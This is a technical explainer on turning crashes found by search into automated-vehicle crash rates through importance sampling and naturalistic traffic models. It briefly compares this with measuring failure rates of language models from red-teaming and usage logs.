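# Turning Driving Failures Found by Search into Crash Rates, and Whether Language-Model Usage Logs Allow the Same

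## Why a list of found crashes is not a crash rate

Developers test automated vehicles, cars whose software steers, brakes and accelerates, in simulators, on closed tracks and on public roads. The tests produce two kinds of result. One is a list of crashes, each a particular situation in which the software failed. The other is a crash rate, such as two crashes per million miles, which a regulator can compare with the rate for human drivers. Importance sampling, a statistical technique, lets testers provoke crashes on purpose and still estimate a rate, provided they also have good records of ordinary traffic. Researchers have begun to ask whether records of ordinary conversations could be used in the same way to estimate failure rates for language models, the software behind chatbots.

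A count of crashes found by search can't show which of two cars is safer without records of how often drivers meet the events that lead to those crashes. Suppose a search through simulated traffic finds 50 crashes for each car. The first car's crashes all start from events that a driver meets once a day, such as the car ahead braking for a light. The second car's all start from events that a driver would meet once a century, such as a ladder sliding off a truck as a motorcycle draws level. As a simplification, assume that each car's 50 crashes come from 50 different events and that each event always ends in a crash. The first car then crashes 50 times a day and the second once every two years. If each car's 50 crashes are instead near-copies of one event, the rates are once a day and once a century.

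### What the search does

Lists like these come from a falsification search, in which an optimiser looks for any situation where the system fails, regardless of how often that situation arises. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) describe the usual method in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*. The tester defines what counts as a failure and picks a score that falls as the car gets closer to failing. For collisions, a common choice is the smallest distance between the car and anything else. The optimiser generates a situation, the simulator runs it, and the optimiser uses the resulting score to choose the next situation. When the score drops below a threshold, the tester has found a crash.

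Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, ran a search of this kind on Apollo, Baidu's driving software. The scenario was a rear-end collision on a straight, dry road in daylight. Four numbers defined each version: the speeds of the two cars, the gap between them, and how hard the front car brakes. Zhou took the ranges of these numbers from reconstructions of real crashes and divided them into steps, which gave 60,480 versions. Each search method was allowed 11,000 tests. The best method, a variant of simulated annealing, produced a crash in 23.02% of its tests. The share was 13.47% for a genetic algorithm and 4.37% for random picks from the same set.

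The car was the same throughout, so the 23.02% mostly reflects how good the search was, not a property of the car. The 4.37% doesn't measure how often crashes happen on the road either, because random picking treats all 60,480 versions as equally likely and the ranges come from the moments before real crashes. This isn't a flaw in the study, because Zhou wanted to cover as many of the dangerous versions as possible, and how often they occur hardly matters for that purpose.

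How far apart the two kinds of number can be is clear from Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They sent one simulated car down 400 metres of two-lane highway, over and over. When the surrounding vehicles behaved with the frequencies found in recordings of ordinary drivers, the car crashed 1.58 times in 10 million tests. When the researchers let some of those vehicles make hostile moves at well-chosen moments, it crashed 3.21 times in a thousand. That is a factor of about 20,000, for the same car on the same road. (Feng and colleagues then correct the second figure by giving each crash a weight.)

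A list of found failures is also usually incomplete. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leave the rest of the space unexplored. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, likewise write that the common methods usually cover only a limited portion of the failures. Even if a tester knew the frequency of every situation on the list, adding those frequencies up would give only a lower bound on the true rate, because the sum would omit the failures that the search never reached.

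### Exposure

What the two cars' lists lack is an exposure model: a statement of how often each situation arises in real use, from which a tester can compute a failure rate. Write x for a situation. In driving, x is typically a short stretch of traffic, with the starting positions and speeds of the vehicles and everything the other drivers then do. The natural distribution p(x) is the probability of situation x in real traffic. Let F(x) be 1 if the car fails in x and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate is then

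μ = Σ p(x) · F(x),

with the sum running over all situations (an integral, if speeds and distances vary continuously). If the system doesn't react the same way every time, F(x) becomes the probability that it fails in x, somewhere between 0 and 1.

Corso and colleagues define falsification as finding any x with F(x) = 1. That definition doesn't involve p(x), so falsification alone doesn't give a failure rate. They list two other tasks that do depend on p(x), finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. An explainer from the Stanford AI Lab gives the same three tasks and adds that p(x) can come from expert knowledge or real-world data. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) points out that estimating the failure probability also accomplishes the other two tasks, because the tester finds failures in the process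 and can rank them by likelihood.

A rate also needs a unit of exposure to count failures against, such as a mile, a cut-in (another car moving into the lane just ahead) or one turn of a conversation. Converting between units requires extra information. Each of Feng and colleagues' tests covers 400 metres, so 1.58 crashes per 10 million tests is about 0.64 per million miles. A rate per cut-in can be converted to a rate per mile only if someone has counted how many cut-ins occur in a mile of driving. The 0.64 also applies to only one piece of simulated highway, so it is a poor comparison for a figure covering all the roads in a country.

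Human crash rates vary for the same sort of reason. Feng and colleagues put the average American driver at 1.9 reported crashes per million miles, a figure from Kalra and Paddock's RAND Corporation report, *Driving to Safety* (2016). Including an allowance for unreported crashes, Kalra and Paddock get 3.82. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses 3 per million. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body of American car insurers, arrived at 4.06 for the human drivers it compared with the robotaxis of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). These figures could all be right, because they count different events in different places. Comparing a car's crash rate with a human one is of little use unless both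 use the same unit and the same definition of a crash.

### The price of simply counting

Driving the car in ordinary traffic and counting the crashes gives a rate without any search and without writing down p(x), because the traffic supplies each situation in its natural proportion. This method, direct counting, is unbiased and easy to explain, but extremely slow.

Suppose n independent trials, each with the same probability μ of a failure. The natural estimate of μ is the number of failures divided by n, and its standard error is √(μ(1−μ)/n). Dividing by μ gives the relative error, the standard error as a fraction of the quantity under study. For small μ it is very nearly

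1/√(nμ).

The product nμ is the expected number of failures, so the precision depends almost entirely on how many crashes the tester observes. A relative error of 10% requires 100 crashes, which take about 53 million miles at 1.9 crashes per million miles. Halving the error to 5% requires four times as many miles, over 200 million.

The formula agrees with the result from the simulated highway above. Feng and colleagues needed 190 million natural tests to estimate the crash rate to within 30% either way. At their crash rate, that many tests should contain about 30 crashes. For 30 crashes, the formula gives a relative error of 18%, and a 90% confidence interval extends 1.645 times as far, which is 30%.

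The more often a car crashes, the fewer miles it takes to measure its crash rate. Liu and colleagues estimate that Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, crashes 3.01 times per thousand miles in simulated city traffic, roughly a thousand times the human rate they use. Measuring that rate to within 10% by counting crashes would take some 33,000 miles. A car that crashes a thousandth as often would need a thousand times the distance, so counting requires the most driving for the cars that somebody might want to approve.

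A tester who only wants to show that a car is no worse than some benchmark needs fewer miles. A car with failure rate μ per trial gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1−μ)^n, or about e^(−nμ), which falls to 5% when nμ is about 3. So if no failures occur in n trials, the tester can state with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Counting each mile as a trial, the tester needs about 1.6 million crash-free miles to match the human figure of 1.9 per million, far fewer than 53 million.

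However, the rule gives only a ceiling on the crash rate, not an estimate. If the car crashes once, the ceiling rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and supporting the same claim takes 2.5 million miles instead of 1.6 million. Good cars will also often fail the test, since even a car with half the human crash rate has only about a 22% chance of driving 1.6 million miles without a crash.

For deaths the distances become enormous. Americans die on the road at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, in the 2013 data that Kalra and Paddock use. They worked out how far a fleet would have to drive to support three different claims, and did so for deaths, injuries and crashes:

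| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures at all, so the rate is at most the human one | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% better than the human one (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

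The first row is the rule of three. The second uses the formula for the relative error in a slightly different form. Estimating the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence requires 96 crashes, or 51 million miles, compared with 53 million in the calculation above. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. They concluded that developers can't gather enough evidence of a car's safety by driving it before release, at least for deaths and injuries.

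The figure of 100 cars is out of date. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* gives Waymo's fleet as more than 4,000. Waymo puts its driverless mileage at over 270 million by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the smallest number in the deaths column, and Clubic reports that 50 million of those miles had come since the end of March. Waymo has now driven enough to measure its rate of injury crashes by counting them. Its own analysis finds 82% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers on comparable roads.

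Waymo's 270 million miles are still too few to show that its cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit him. It is debatable whether that death reflects on Waymo's driving, but a count of all deaths regardless of fault has to include it. Even if it were the only one, the 95% upper bound would be about 1.8 deaths per 100 million miles, well above the human rate of 1.09. Clubic reports that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to treat fatal crashes separately. These miles also came from a service already open to the public, whereas Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer could show before opening one.

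### The same gap in language models

A language model takes a prompt, the text that a user or tester gives it, and assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text. Its reply, called a sampled answer, is drawn at random from those probabilities, so the same prompt can get a harmless reply nine times and a harmful one the tenth. In automated red-teaming, a program, often a second language model, writes and rewrites prompts until some of them produce answers that the developer wants to prevent.

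Red-teaming a language model is a falsification search with prompts in place of traffic. As with the two cars, the number of failures found does not give the failure rate. Fifty harmful answers might come from questions that thousands of people type every day or from strings that no user would ever write, and a more determined search would have found 500. In the notation above, a red-teamer learns something about F(x) for the prompts that the search reached but nothing about p(x).

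To get a failure rate for a car or a chatbot, the tester also needs to know how often the situations behind the failures occur in real use, and how much more often the search produced them. For cars, researchers can estimate the real-use frequency by recording traffic. Does anyone know the equivalent frequency for language models?

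## How an importance weight turns distorted tests into a natural frequency

In Feng, Sun and colleagues' highway simulation, the car crashed about 20,000 times as often in hostile traffic as in ordinary traffic. To estimate the ordinary crash rate from the hostile tests, a tester has to count each crash, on average, as about 1/20,000 of a crash. Testers can use importance sampling to calculate how much each crash should count without running millions of ordinary tests.

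The idea is easiest to see with a single event. Say that ordinary drivers make a certain dangerous cut-in once in 10,000 opportunities, and that the testers make it happen once in 10. The cut-in is then a thousand times too common in the tests, so a crash that follows from it should count as a thousandth of a crash. This factor is the importance weight,

w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

Here p(x) is the natural probability of situation x, as before, and q(x) is the probability that the testers' procedure produces it. The distribution q is called the proposal distribution.

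### The derivation

The failure rate is μ = Σ p(x) · F(x), the average of the failure indicator F when situations come from real traffic. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

μ = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · F(x) = Σ q(x) · w(x) · F(x).

The last expression is also an average, but of w(x) · F(x), and over situations that come from q. So the tester draws n situations from q, runs them all, and computes

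μ̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) · F(xᵢ).

A test with a crash adds its weight to the sum, and a test without one adds nothing. The sum is then divided by the number of tests, not the number of crashes. If the tester repeated the whole experiment many times, the estimates would average out to exactly μ, even with a poor choice of q. A poor choice makes the estimates noisier.

The derivation relies on two conditions. First, q(x) must be positive wherever p(x) is positive and the system fails (Owen 2018, *Monte Carlo*, lecture slides). Otherwise some real crashes can never occur in the tests, and no weight can correct for their absence. Second, the tester must be able to compute the weight. The tester therefore has to be able to draw from the proposal q and evaluate it at any given point (*Optimality in importance sampling*, 2025), and the exposure model has to supply p at the same points. Neither condition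 concerns the car's software, which can remain a black box.

Sometimes a tester knows p only up to a constant factor. They may know, for instance, that one cut-in is three times as common as another, but not how common either is. Dividing the weighted sum of failures by the sum of all the weights cancels the constant, but this self-normalised estimate is risky for rare failures. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, estimated a probability of 1% from 40 draws, using a proposal centred on the edge of the rare region. The ordinary weighted estimate had a mean squared error of 0.068 (in squared percentage points), while the self-normalised estimate had 4.14, which was worse than the 2.475 from sampling p directly.

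### The best proposal requires the answer

How noisy the estimate is depends on q. For a system that always reacts the same way, the variance is

Var(μ̂) = (1/n) · [Σ p(x)² · F(x)/q(x) − μ²].

Since q(x) is in the denominator, the sum becomes large if the tests rarely produce a situation that causes a sizable share of real crashes. A crash in that situation has a huge weight, so the estimate changes greatly depending on whether the tests happen to include one.

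It's possible to choose q so that the variance is zero. Take

q*(x) = p(x) · F(x)/μ,

which is the natural distribution restricted to failures. Every test then ends in a crash and every crash has weight μ, so a single test would give the exact answer. The difficulty is that nobody can write q* down without knowing where the car fails, and its formula contains μ, which is the number that the tester wanted in the first place.

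Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of random-walk methods, can draw situations from q* without knowing the constant μ, because it needs only the product p(x) · F(x). Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Model-Based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, treat validation as sampling from this distribution of failures, and look for methods that can explore it without converging on a single kind of failure. Such draws show what real crashes would look like, but they can't give the crash rate by themselves, because each draw has weight μ, which is still unknown.

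The formula changes if the same situation sometimes leads to failure and sometimes doesn't. Corso and colleagues' survey reports a proof by Uesato and colleagues that the best proposal is then proportional to p(x) times the square root of the probability of failure in x. If one situation leads to failure once in 100 tries and an equally common one does so once in 10,000, the tester should run the first 10 times as often as the second, not 100 times. Even this proposal leaves some variance, because the outcome of each test is partly random.

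### A worked example

Let a single number X measure how severe a cut-in is, taking into account how close the other car comes and how much slower it is going. Assume that in real traffic X has an exponential distribution with mean 1, so p(x) = e^(−x). Most cut-ins are mild, and each extra unit of severity makes them about 2.7 times rarer. The car under test crashes whenever X exceeds 14. Its crash rate per cut-in is

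μ = ∫₁₄^∞ e^(−x) dx = e^(−14),

or about 8.3 crashes in ten million cut-ins. A relative error of 10% requires 100 crashes, so direct counting takes 100/μ, about 120 million cut-ins.

Now let the tester draw X from an exponential distribution with mean 14 instead:

q(x) = (1/14) · e^(−x/14), which gives w(x) = 14 · e^(−13x/14).

About 37% of the tests (1/e) now end in a crash. A crash at severity 14 has a weight of about 3.2 in 100,000. At severity 20 the weight is about 1.2 in ten million, because cut-ins that violent are fairly common in the tests but almost never happen on the road.

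To find how many tests this takes, work out the sum in the variance formula, which is now an integral:

∫₁₄^∞ p(x)²/q(x) dx = 14 ∫₁₄^∞ e^(−27x/14) dx = (196/27) · e^(−27).

Dividing by μ² = e^(−28) gives (196/27) · e, about 19.7. Subtracting 1 leaves a relative variance of 18.7 per test, so the relative error after n tests is √(18.7/n). The error falls to 10% after about 1,900 tests, whereas direct counting needs 120 million.

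About 700 of those 1,900 tests end in a crash, whereas direct counting needs only 100 crashes for the same precision. Direct counting needs fewer because every crash counts equally. In the weighted estimate, the few crashes just above severity 14 supply most of the total, and the hundreds of more violent ones add very little.

The tester doesn't have to guess the mean of 14 exactly. The same calculation gives about 4,500 tests for a mean of 5 and about 3,200 for a mean of 50. The ideal proposal would be 14 plus an exponential with mean 1, which gives every crash the weight e^(−14).

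Real situations involve many variables, and distorting the wrong ones can make the estimate very imprecise. Owen estimates the probability that a software project with ten tasks, each taking a random time, will exceed 70 days. Making all ten tasks four times as long on average produced plenty of late projects, but one of the 10,000 runs had 43% of the total weight, and the whole set was only as informative as about five equally weighted runs. He then lengthened only the four tasks that determine the finishing date. With 200,000 runs, this gave a probability of 3.2 in 100,000 with a standard error of about 1%, and a variance about 1,200 times lower than with direct sampling.

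In *Intelligent Driving Intelligence Test for Autonomous Vehicles with Naturalistic and Adversarial Environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues apply the same principle to driving tests. They draw only the critical variables from the distorted distribution and draw the rest from the natural one. A stretch of traffic is a sequence of moves by many drivers, so its weight is the product of the ratios p/q for each move. The ratio is 1 wherever the testers leave a driver alone. If they make two independent moves each a thousand times more frequent than normal, a crash that involves both gets a weight of one millionth.

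### Why a crash found by an optimiser has no weight

Suppose the tester had instead run an optimiser on the cut-in example and found 50 crashes at severities between 14.1 and 30. The exposure model gives p(x) for each crash, but there is no q(x) because the tester didn't draw the severities from a stated distribution. The optimiser chose each severity based on earlier tests, and the number of crashes it found near 14.1 depends on its step size and when it stopped. Without q(x), the tester can't calculate the weights needed to estimate the crash rate.

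Adding up the natural probabilities of the 50 crashes doesn't give the crash rate either. Severity varies continuously, so the probability of a cut-in with any exact severity is zero, and so is the sum. The crash rate depends on the probability of the whole range of severities above 14, and we can't tell from a list of points how far that range extends.

Zhou's search of 60,480 rear-end scenarios includes both random picks and tests chosen by simulated annealing. The random picks gave every scenario the same chance, so q(x) = 1/60,480. If someone knew p(x), how common each scenario is in real traffic, they could weight each crash among the random picks by 60,480 · p(x) and compute a rate. Nobody can do the same for the crashes that simulated annealing found, even if the software recorded the probability of every random move. A move typically leads to a neighbour of the last scenario, so anything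 further away has zero probability of being drawn, which breaks the condition that q must cover all the failures.

The crashes an optimiser finds are still useful, because they show where the car fails. There are three main ways to use that knowledge to estimate a crash rate.

### Fitting a proposal and sampling afresh

The tester can build a known distribution, q, around the crashes that the search found and draw new situations from it. Because q is known, the tester can weight each new test. Lipkis and Agogino do this in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. They train a program to cause failures, turn what it has learned into a simulated environment with a known q(x), and weight each failure that then occurs by p/q. The original crashes only help to choose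 q, and the estimate doesn't include them.

The cross-entropy method automates the fitting. The tester chooses a family of distributions, such as the exponentials, and the method looks for the member closest to the ideal q*. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(q*(x)/q(x)) when x comes from q*. The closest exponential is the one with the same mean as q*. In the cut-in example that mean is 15, the average severity of natural crashes.

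Finding that average would normally require some crashes, and a thousand draws from ordinary traffic will almost certainly contain none. The method gets round this with temporary thresholds that are easier to reach. Following Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn, in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, the steps for the cut-in example are:

1. Draw a batch of severities from the current distribution, which at the start is p.
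2. Find the severity that only the top tenth of the batch exceeds, and use it as a temporary threshold. If it is above 14, use 14.
3. Average the severities above the threshold, weighting each by p/q. Make the result the mean of the new distribution.
4. Repeat until the threshold has reached 14.
5. Fix the distribution, draw a fresh and larger batch from it, and compute the weighted estimate of μ.

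With large batches, this takes three rounds. The first sets the threshold at 2.3 and the mean at 3.3, and the second raises them to 7.6 and 8.6. In the third round the top tenth starts at 19.8, so the threshold becomes 14 and the mean 15. A proposal with mean 15 needs about 1,900 tests for a 10% error, the same as one with mean 14. A tester with a real car wouldn't know the severity scale in advance, and would rank the tests by a measured score such as the smallest distance between the cars.

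Kroese and colleagues try the method on a network of ten activities with random durations, to estimate the probability that the longest path takes more than 20 units of time. After five rounds of 100,000 runs, they draw a final sample of a million, which gives an estimate of 1.72 in a million with a relative error of 2%. Direct sampling with a million runs gives 3 in a million with a relative error of 60%, and would need about 1.5 billion runs to reach 2%. In another example, with 80 variables, the method returns 3 × 10⁻²⁸ when the true probability is about 8.1 × 10⁻²⁸, and Kroese and colleagues find in similar experiments that its estimates become less reliable as the number of variables grows.

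Researchers have applied this approach to cars since at least 2006. *Adaptive importance sampling for probabilistic validation of advanced driver assistance systems* (Gietelink, De Schutter and Verhaegen, 2006) refits the proposal each round by smoothing over the previous round's results. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (Zhao, 2016) applies the cross-entropy method to lane changes.

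A single exponential or bell curve can follow only one group of failures, and Owen shows a case with two equal groups in which the cross-entropy method finds one of them and reports about half the true probability. If the search has found several failure regions, the tester can give each its own distribution and mix them:

q(x) = α₁q₁(x) + α₂q₂(x) + …, with shares α that add up to 1.

For each test, the tester picks a component at random according to the shares, then draws the situation from it. The weight should use the density of the whole mixture rather than that of the component that produced the situation. Both choices give unbiased estimates, but using the whole mixture gives lower variance.

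One of the components can be the natural distribution, p. Hesterberg calls the result a defensive mixture. If a share λ of the tests comes from p, then q(x) is at least λ · p(x) everywhere, so no weight can exceed 1/λ. He generally uses a λ between 0.1 and 0.5. In the cut-in example, drawing a tenth of the tests from ordinary traffic raises the number required only from about 1,900 to about 2,100. In Hesterberg's example, a 10% share raised the error of the ordinary estimate slightly, from 0.068 to 0.075, and cut the error of the self-normalised estimate from 4.14 to 0.24.

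A defensive mixture also guarantees that q covers every failure, since any situation that can occur in traffic can now occur in the tests. But for failures the other components miss, the mixture works like direct counting with a tenth of the tests. If those failures happen a few times in ten million, a couple of thousand tests won't contain one.

### Mapping the failure region

A tester can also find the boundary between situations where the car crashes and situations where it doesn't, then add up the natural probability of all the situations on the crash side. In the cut-in example, the boundary is a single number. Starting with a range of 0 to 40 and testing the midpoint each time, a tester needs 12 tests to locate it within 0.01. The formula for p then gives the crash rate with an error of about 1%. This method needs no weight, and it doesn't matter how the tester chose the 12 severities.

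Twelve tests are far fewer than 1,900, but the reduction depends on assuming that the car crashes above some threshold and nowhere else. Suppose that a software fault also makes it crash at severities between 5.0 and 5.1. Cut-ins in that band are so much more common than those above 14 that they would cause about 770 times as many crashes, yet none of the 12 tests would be near it.

With more variables, the boundary becomes a surface, and the tester needs a statistical model to predict the results between tests. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* describes a procedure that fits such a model in repeated rounds to predict failures, then estimates the failure probability by importance sampling. Corso and colleagues discuss simpler versions that train a classifier to separate safe situations from unsafe ones. A classifier usually needs more than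 one failure to learn from, so the approach suits systems whose failures are fairly easy to find. Spreading tests evenly over the space also stops working when there are many variables. One remedy they report is to learn from earlier versions of the same software, which fail more often but in related ways.

A tester can use the map without trusting it completely. The tester chooses a proposal that draws mostly from the region where the model predicts crashes and partly from p, then runs the real software on the draws. A mistake in the map then mainly means more tests are needed, whereas adding up p over the predicted region would make the crash rate itself wrong.

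### Climbing to the failures in stages

Adaptive multilevel splitting reaches the failures through a series of events that are each only moderately unlikely. It goes back to work by Kahn and Harris in 1951. In the cut-in example, with thresholds 0 < a₁ < a₂ < … < 14, the crash probability is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(X > 14) = P(X > a₁) · P(X > a₂ | X > a₁) · … · P(X > 14 | X > a_last).

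Corso and colleagues describe the algorithm. The tester draws N situations from p, runs them, ranks them by how close the car came to a crash, and keeps the worst tenth. The score of the least severe situation kept becomes the first threshold, and the first factor is 0.1. The tester then copies the kept situations until there are N again. Each copy takes a short random walk to a nearby situation, since exact copies would add nothing new. The walk favours moves that are likely under p and rejects any that fall below the threshold. This gives N situations that follow the natural distribution above the first threshold. The tester ranks these, keeps the worst tenth, and repeats the process until the threshold reaches an actual crash.

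For the cut-ins, the thresholds are 2.3, 4.6, 6.9, 9.2, 11.5 and 13.8. A tenth of all cut-ins exceed the first threshold, and a tenth of those that exceed each threshold also exceed the next. Of those that exceed 13.8, a fraction of 0.83 also exceed 14. The product is 0.1⁶ × 0.83, or 8.3 in ten million, which is the correct probability.

If the situations at every stage were independent, a 10% error would take about 5,400 of them per stage, or 38,000 in all, and the random walks add more. This is about 20 times as many as importance sampling needs with a good proposal, but only about 1/3,000 as many as direct counting needs. With splitting, the tester doesn't need to choose a family of distributions, and Corso and colleagues say that it handles large numbers of variables better than the cross-entropy method does. But splitting needs a score that measures how close a harmless test came to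 failing, so it doesn't help if every test returns only "crash" or "no crash".

### The most likely failure is not the failure rate

Adaptive stress testing is easy to confuse with these methods because it also uses p(x). *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) describes it as treating the search for failures as a reinforcement learning problem, where the goal is to find the most likely failures under a given probability model. This is useful to engineers because the most likely crash is probably worth fixing, while one that requires several unlikely events may not be.

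The probability of the most likely failure doesn't give the crash rate. Suppose one car fails in a single situation, which has a probability of two in a billion, and another fails in 1,000 situations, each with a probability of one in a billion. The first car's most likely failure is twice as probable as any of the second's, but the second car crashes 500 times as often.

In the cut-in example, the most likely crash has severity 14, just past the threshold. The natural density there is e^(−14), which equals the crash rate only because of the units used for severity. On a scale with ten times as many points, the density at the threshold would fall to a tenth of its value, but the car would crash just as often.

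## Where the natural frequencies of traffic come from

The cut-in example assumed that p(x) was an exponential distribution with mean 1. For a real car, researchers have to estimate p(x) from recordings of how people drive. An error in that estimate carries through the importance weights into the crash rate, and running more tests doesn't remove it.

### Recording ordinary drivers

Several studies in this field use the same naturalistic driving data, which are recordings of ordinary drivers in ordinary traffic. The data come from the Safety Pilot Model Deployment, a programme in Ann Arbor, Michigan, that followed 2,842 vehicles for over two years. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports that the programme had logged 34.9 million miles by April 2016. Only 98 of the cars had a sensor that measured the distance to the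 vehicle ahead, so the models of how drivers behave around each other draw on far fewer miles.

Zhao and colleagues wanted to know how the car in front speeds up and slows down. From 1.3 million miles, they kept the stretches in which a recording car followed the same vehicle for more than 50 seconds, at a distance of up to 90 metres, with no lane changes and nobody cutting in between. This left 163,332 stretches. They then fitted a formula for the front car's acceleration at the next time step:

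a(k+1) = h₀ + h₁ · a(k) + h₂ · v(k) + u.

Here a(k) and v(k) are the front car's current acceleration and speed, the h's are constants fitted to the recordings, and u is a random number from a normal distribution (a bell curve). The formula gives a probability density for every possible next acceleration, which a tester needs to compute weights.

*Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in the Frontal Cut-in Scenario* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) reports 403,581 lane changes in just over 2 million miles and uses the 173,692 in which the gap was closing. These closing cut-ins occurred about once every 11.5 miles, so a tester can divide a crash rate per closing cut-in by 11.5 to get a rate per mile.

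Huang and colleagues describe each cut-in with three numbers: the speed of the car cutting in, its distance, and the time to collision (distance divided by closing speed). They model the reciprocals of the last two so that dangerous cut-ins have high values. In an earlier version of the model, each reciprocal had a single distribution. The researchers compared 17 standard families and chose a Pareto distribution for the reciprocal of distance and an exponential for the reciprocal of time to collision, fitted separately in three speed bands. To simulate a cut-in, the tester draws a speed from the recordings and the other two numbers from the fitted distributions.

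The trouble with a single curve is that the fit depends almost entirely on ordinary driving. The usual method, maximum likelihood, picks the parameters that make the whole data set most probable. Nearly all cut-ins are mild, so the mild ones settle the parameters, and the curve can be badly wrong for the few dangerous ones. Huang and colleagues therefore switched to piecewise mixtures. They cut the range into pieces, fit a separate curve to the observations in each piece, and join the curves:

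p(x) = π₁p₁(x) + π₂p₂(x) + …,

where πᵢ is the share of the observations that fall in piece i. For distance they use three exponentials. For time to collision they use a blend of two bell curves for ordinary cut-ins and an exponential for the dangerous end. The mild cut-ins can no longer distort the dangerous end, but the last curve now has far fewer observations behind it.

### From one manoeuvre to a whole stretch of traffic

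In the cut-in model, the other driver makes one random choice and then behaves predictably. The model also does not account for how the car under test drives. Other drivers may cut in more often in front of a car that leaves long gaps, but the model uses the same frequencies for that car as for one that tailgates.

A naturalistic driving environment (NDE) deals with both problems. It is a traffic simulator whose vehicles perform each manoeuvre as often as drivers do in naturalistic driving data. Each vehicle repeatedly picks its next manoeuvre at random, with probabilities that depend on the traffic around it at that moment. Feng and colleagues built the highway for their 2021 tests this way, using recordings from Safety Pilot and a second Michigan programme.

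Write s(k) for the positions and speeds of all the vehicles at time step k, and u(k) for the moves that the other drivers make at that step. The natural probability of a whole episode is then

P(x) = P(s(0)) · P(u(0) | s(0)) · P(u(1) | s(1)) · … · P(u(T) | s(T)).

The first factor is the probability of the starting positions. Each later factor is the probability of the drivers' moves given the traffic they face. If drivers choose independently, each of these later factors is the product of the individual drivers' probabilities. For example, if one driver has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing lanes in a time step and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of braking hard in the same step, the chance of both is 1 in 10 million.

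That multiplication is wrong if both drivers are reacting to the same thing, such as a mattress on the road. Both moves are then likely to happen together, but the simulator gives the pair too low a probability unless s(k) includes the mattress. The formula also assumes that the next move depends only on the present state. A driver who looks at a phone for four seconds breaks this assumption unless the simulator keeps track of who is distracted.

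Small errors can also build up. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) describes a 20-second overtaking episode with 201 time steps and seven variables per step, or over 1,400 numbers. If the model's probability for every step leading to a crash were 1% too high, its probability for the whole 201-step sequence would be about 7 times the true value. Even in this study, some of p(x) doesn't come from data. The researchers drew one of the starting distances uniformly from 20 to 100 metres, and the matching closing speed uniformly from 5 to 10 metres per second.

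### NeuralNDE

*Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues at Michigan, 2023) replaced the fitted formulas with a neural network called NeuralNDE. The network was trained on recordings from roadside sensors at a two-lane Ann Arbor roundabout with the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan. It takes the last two seconds of movement of up to 32 vehicles and outputs a probability distribution over their next positions. The simulator draws from that distribution, moves the vehicles, and repeats every 0.4 seconds. During training, a second network is trained to distinguish simulated trajectories from real ones, which pushes the first towards realistic driving.

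A network trained this way reproduces ordinary traffic well, but its simulated vehicles can crash far too often because the training data contain very few crashes and near misses. Yan and colleagues therefore added a filter. Whenever the network predicts a collision at the next step, the simulator lets it happen with a certain acceptance probability. Otherwise, another network moves the vehicles to nearby safe positions.

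The researchers set the acceptance probability from real crash records. They start with a guess, run the simulator, multiply the guess by the ratio of the real crash rate to the simulated one, and repeat until the two rates agree. They then adjust the acceptance probability for each type of crash, raising it for types that are too rare in the simulator and lowering it for types that are too common.

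After about 15,000 simulated hours, the crash rate was 1.25 per 10,000 kilometres, against 1.21 at the real roundabout. The mix of crash types also closely matched police reports from 2016 to 2020. This agreement is weak evidence that the simulator is realistic, because Yan and colleagues tuned the acceptance probabilities to match those same figures.

Crash severity is a better test because the tuning didn't use it, and the simulated severities were also close to those in the police reports. Near misses are also a better test. Yan and colleagues compared how often vehicles came within 10 metres of each other and how close they got, as well as the time between one vehicle leaving a patch of road and another entering it. Both simulated distributions were close to the recorded ones. All these comparisons use the roundabout that supplied the training data, so they don't show how well the network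 would do elsewhere.

### Scaling human errors until the crashes match

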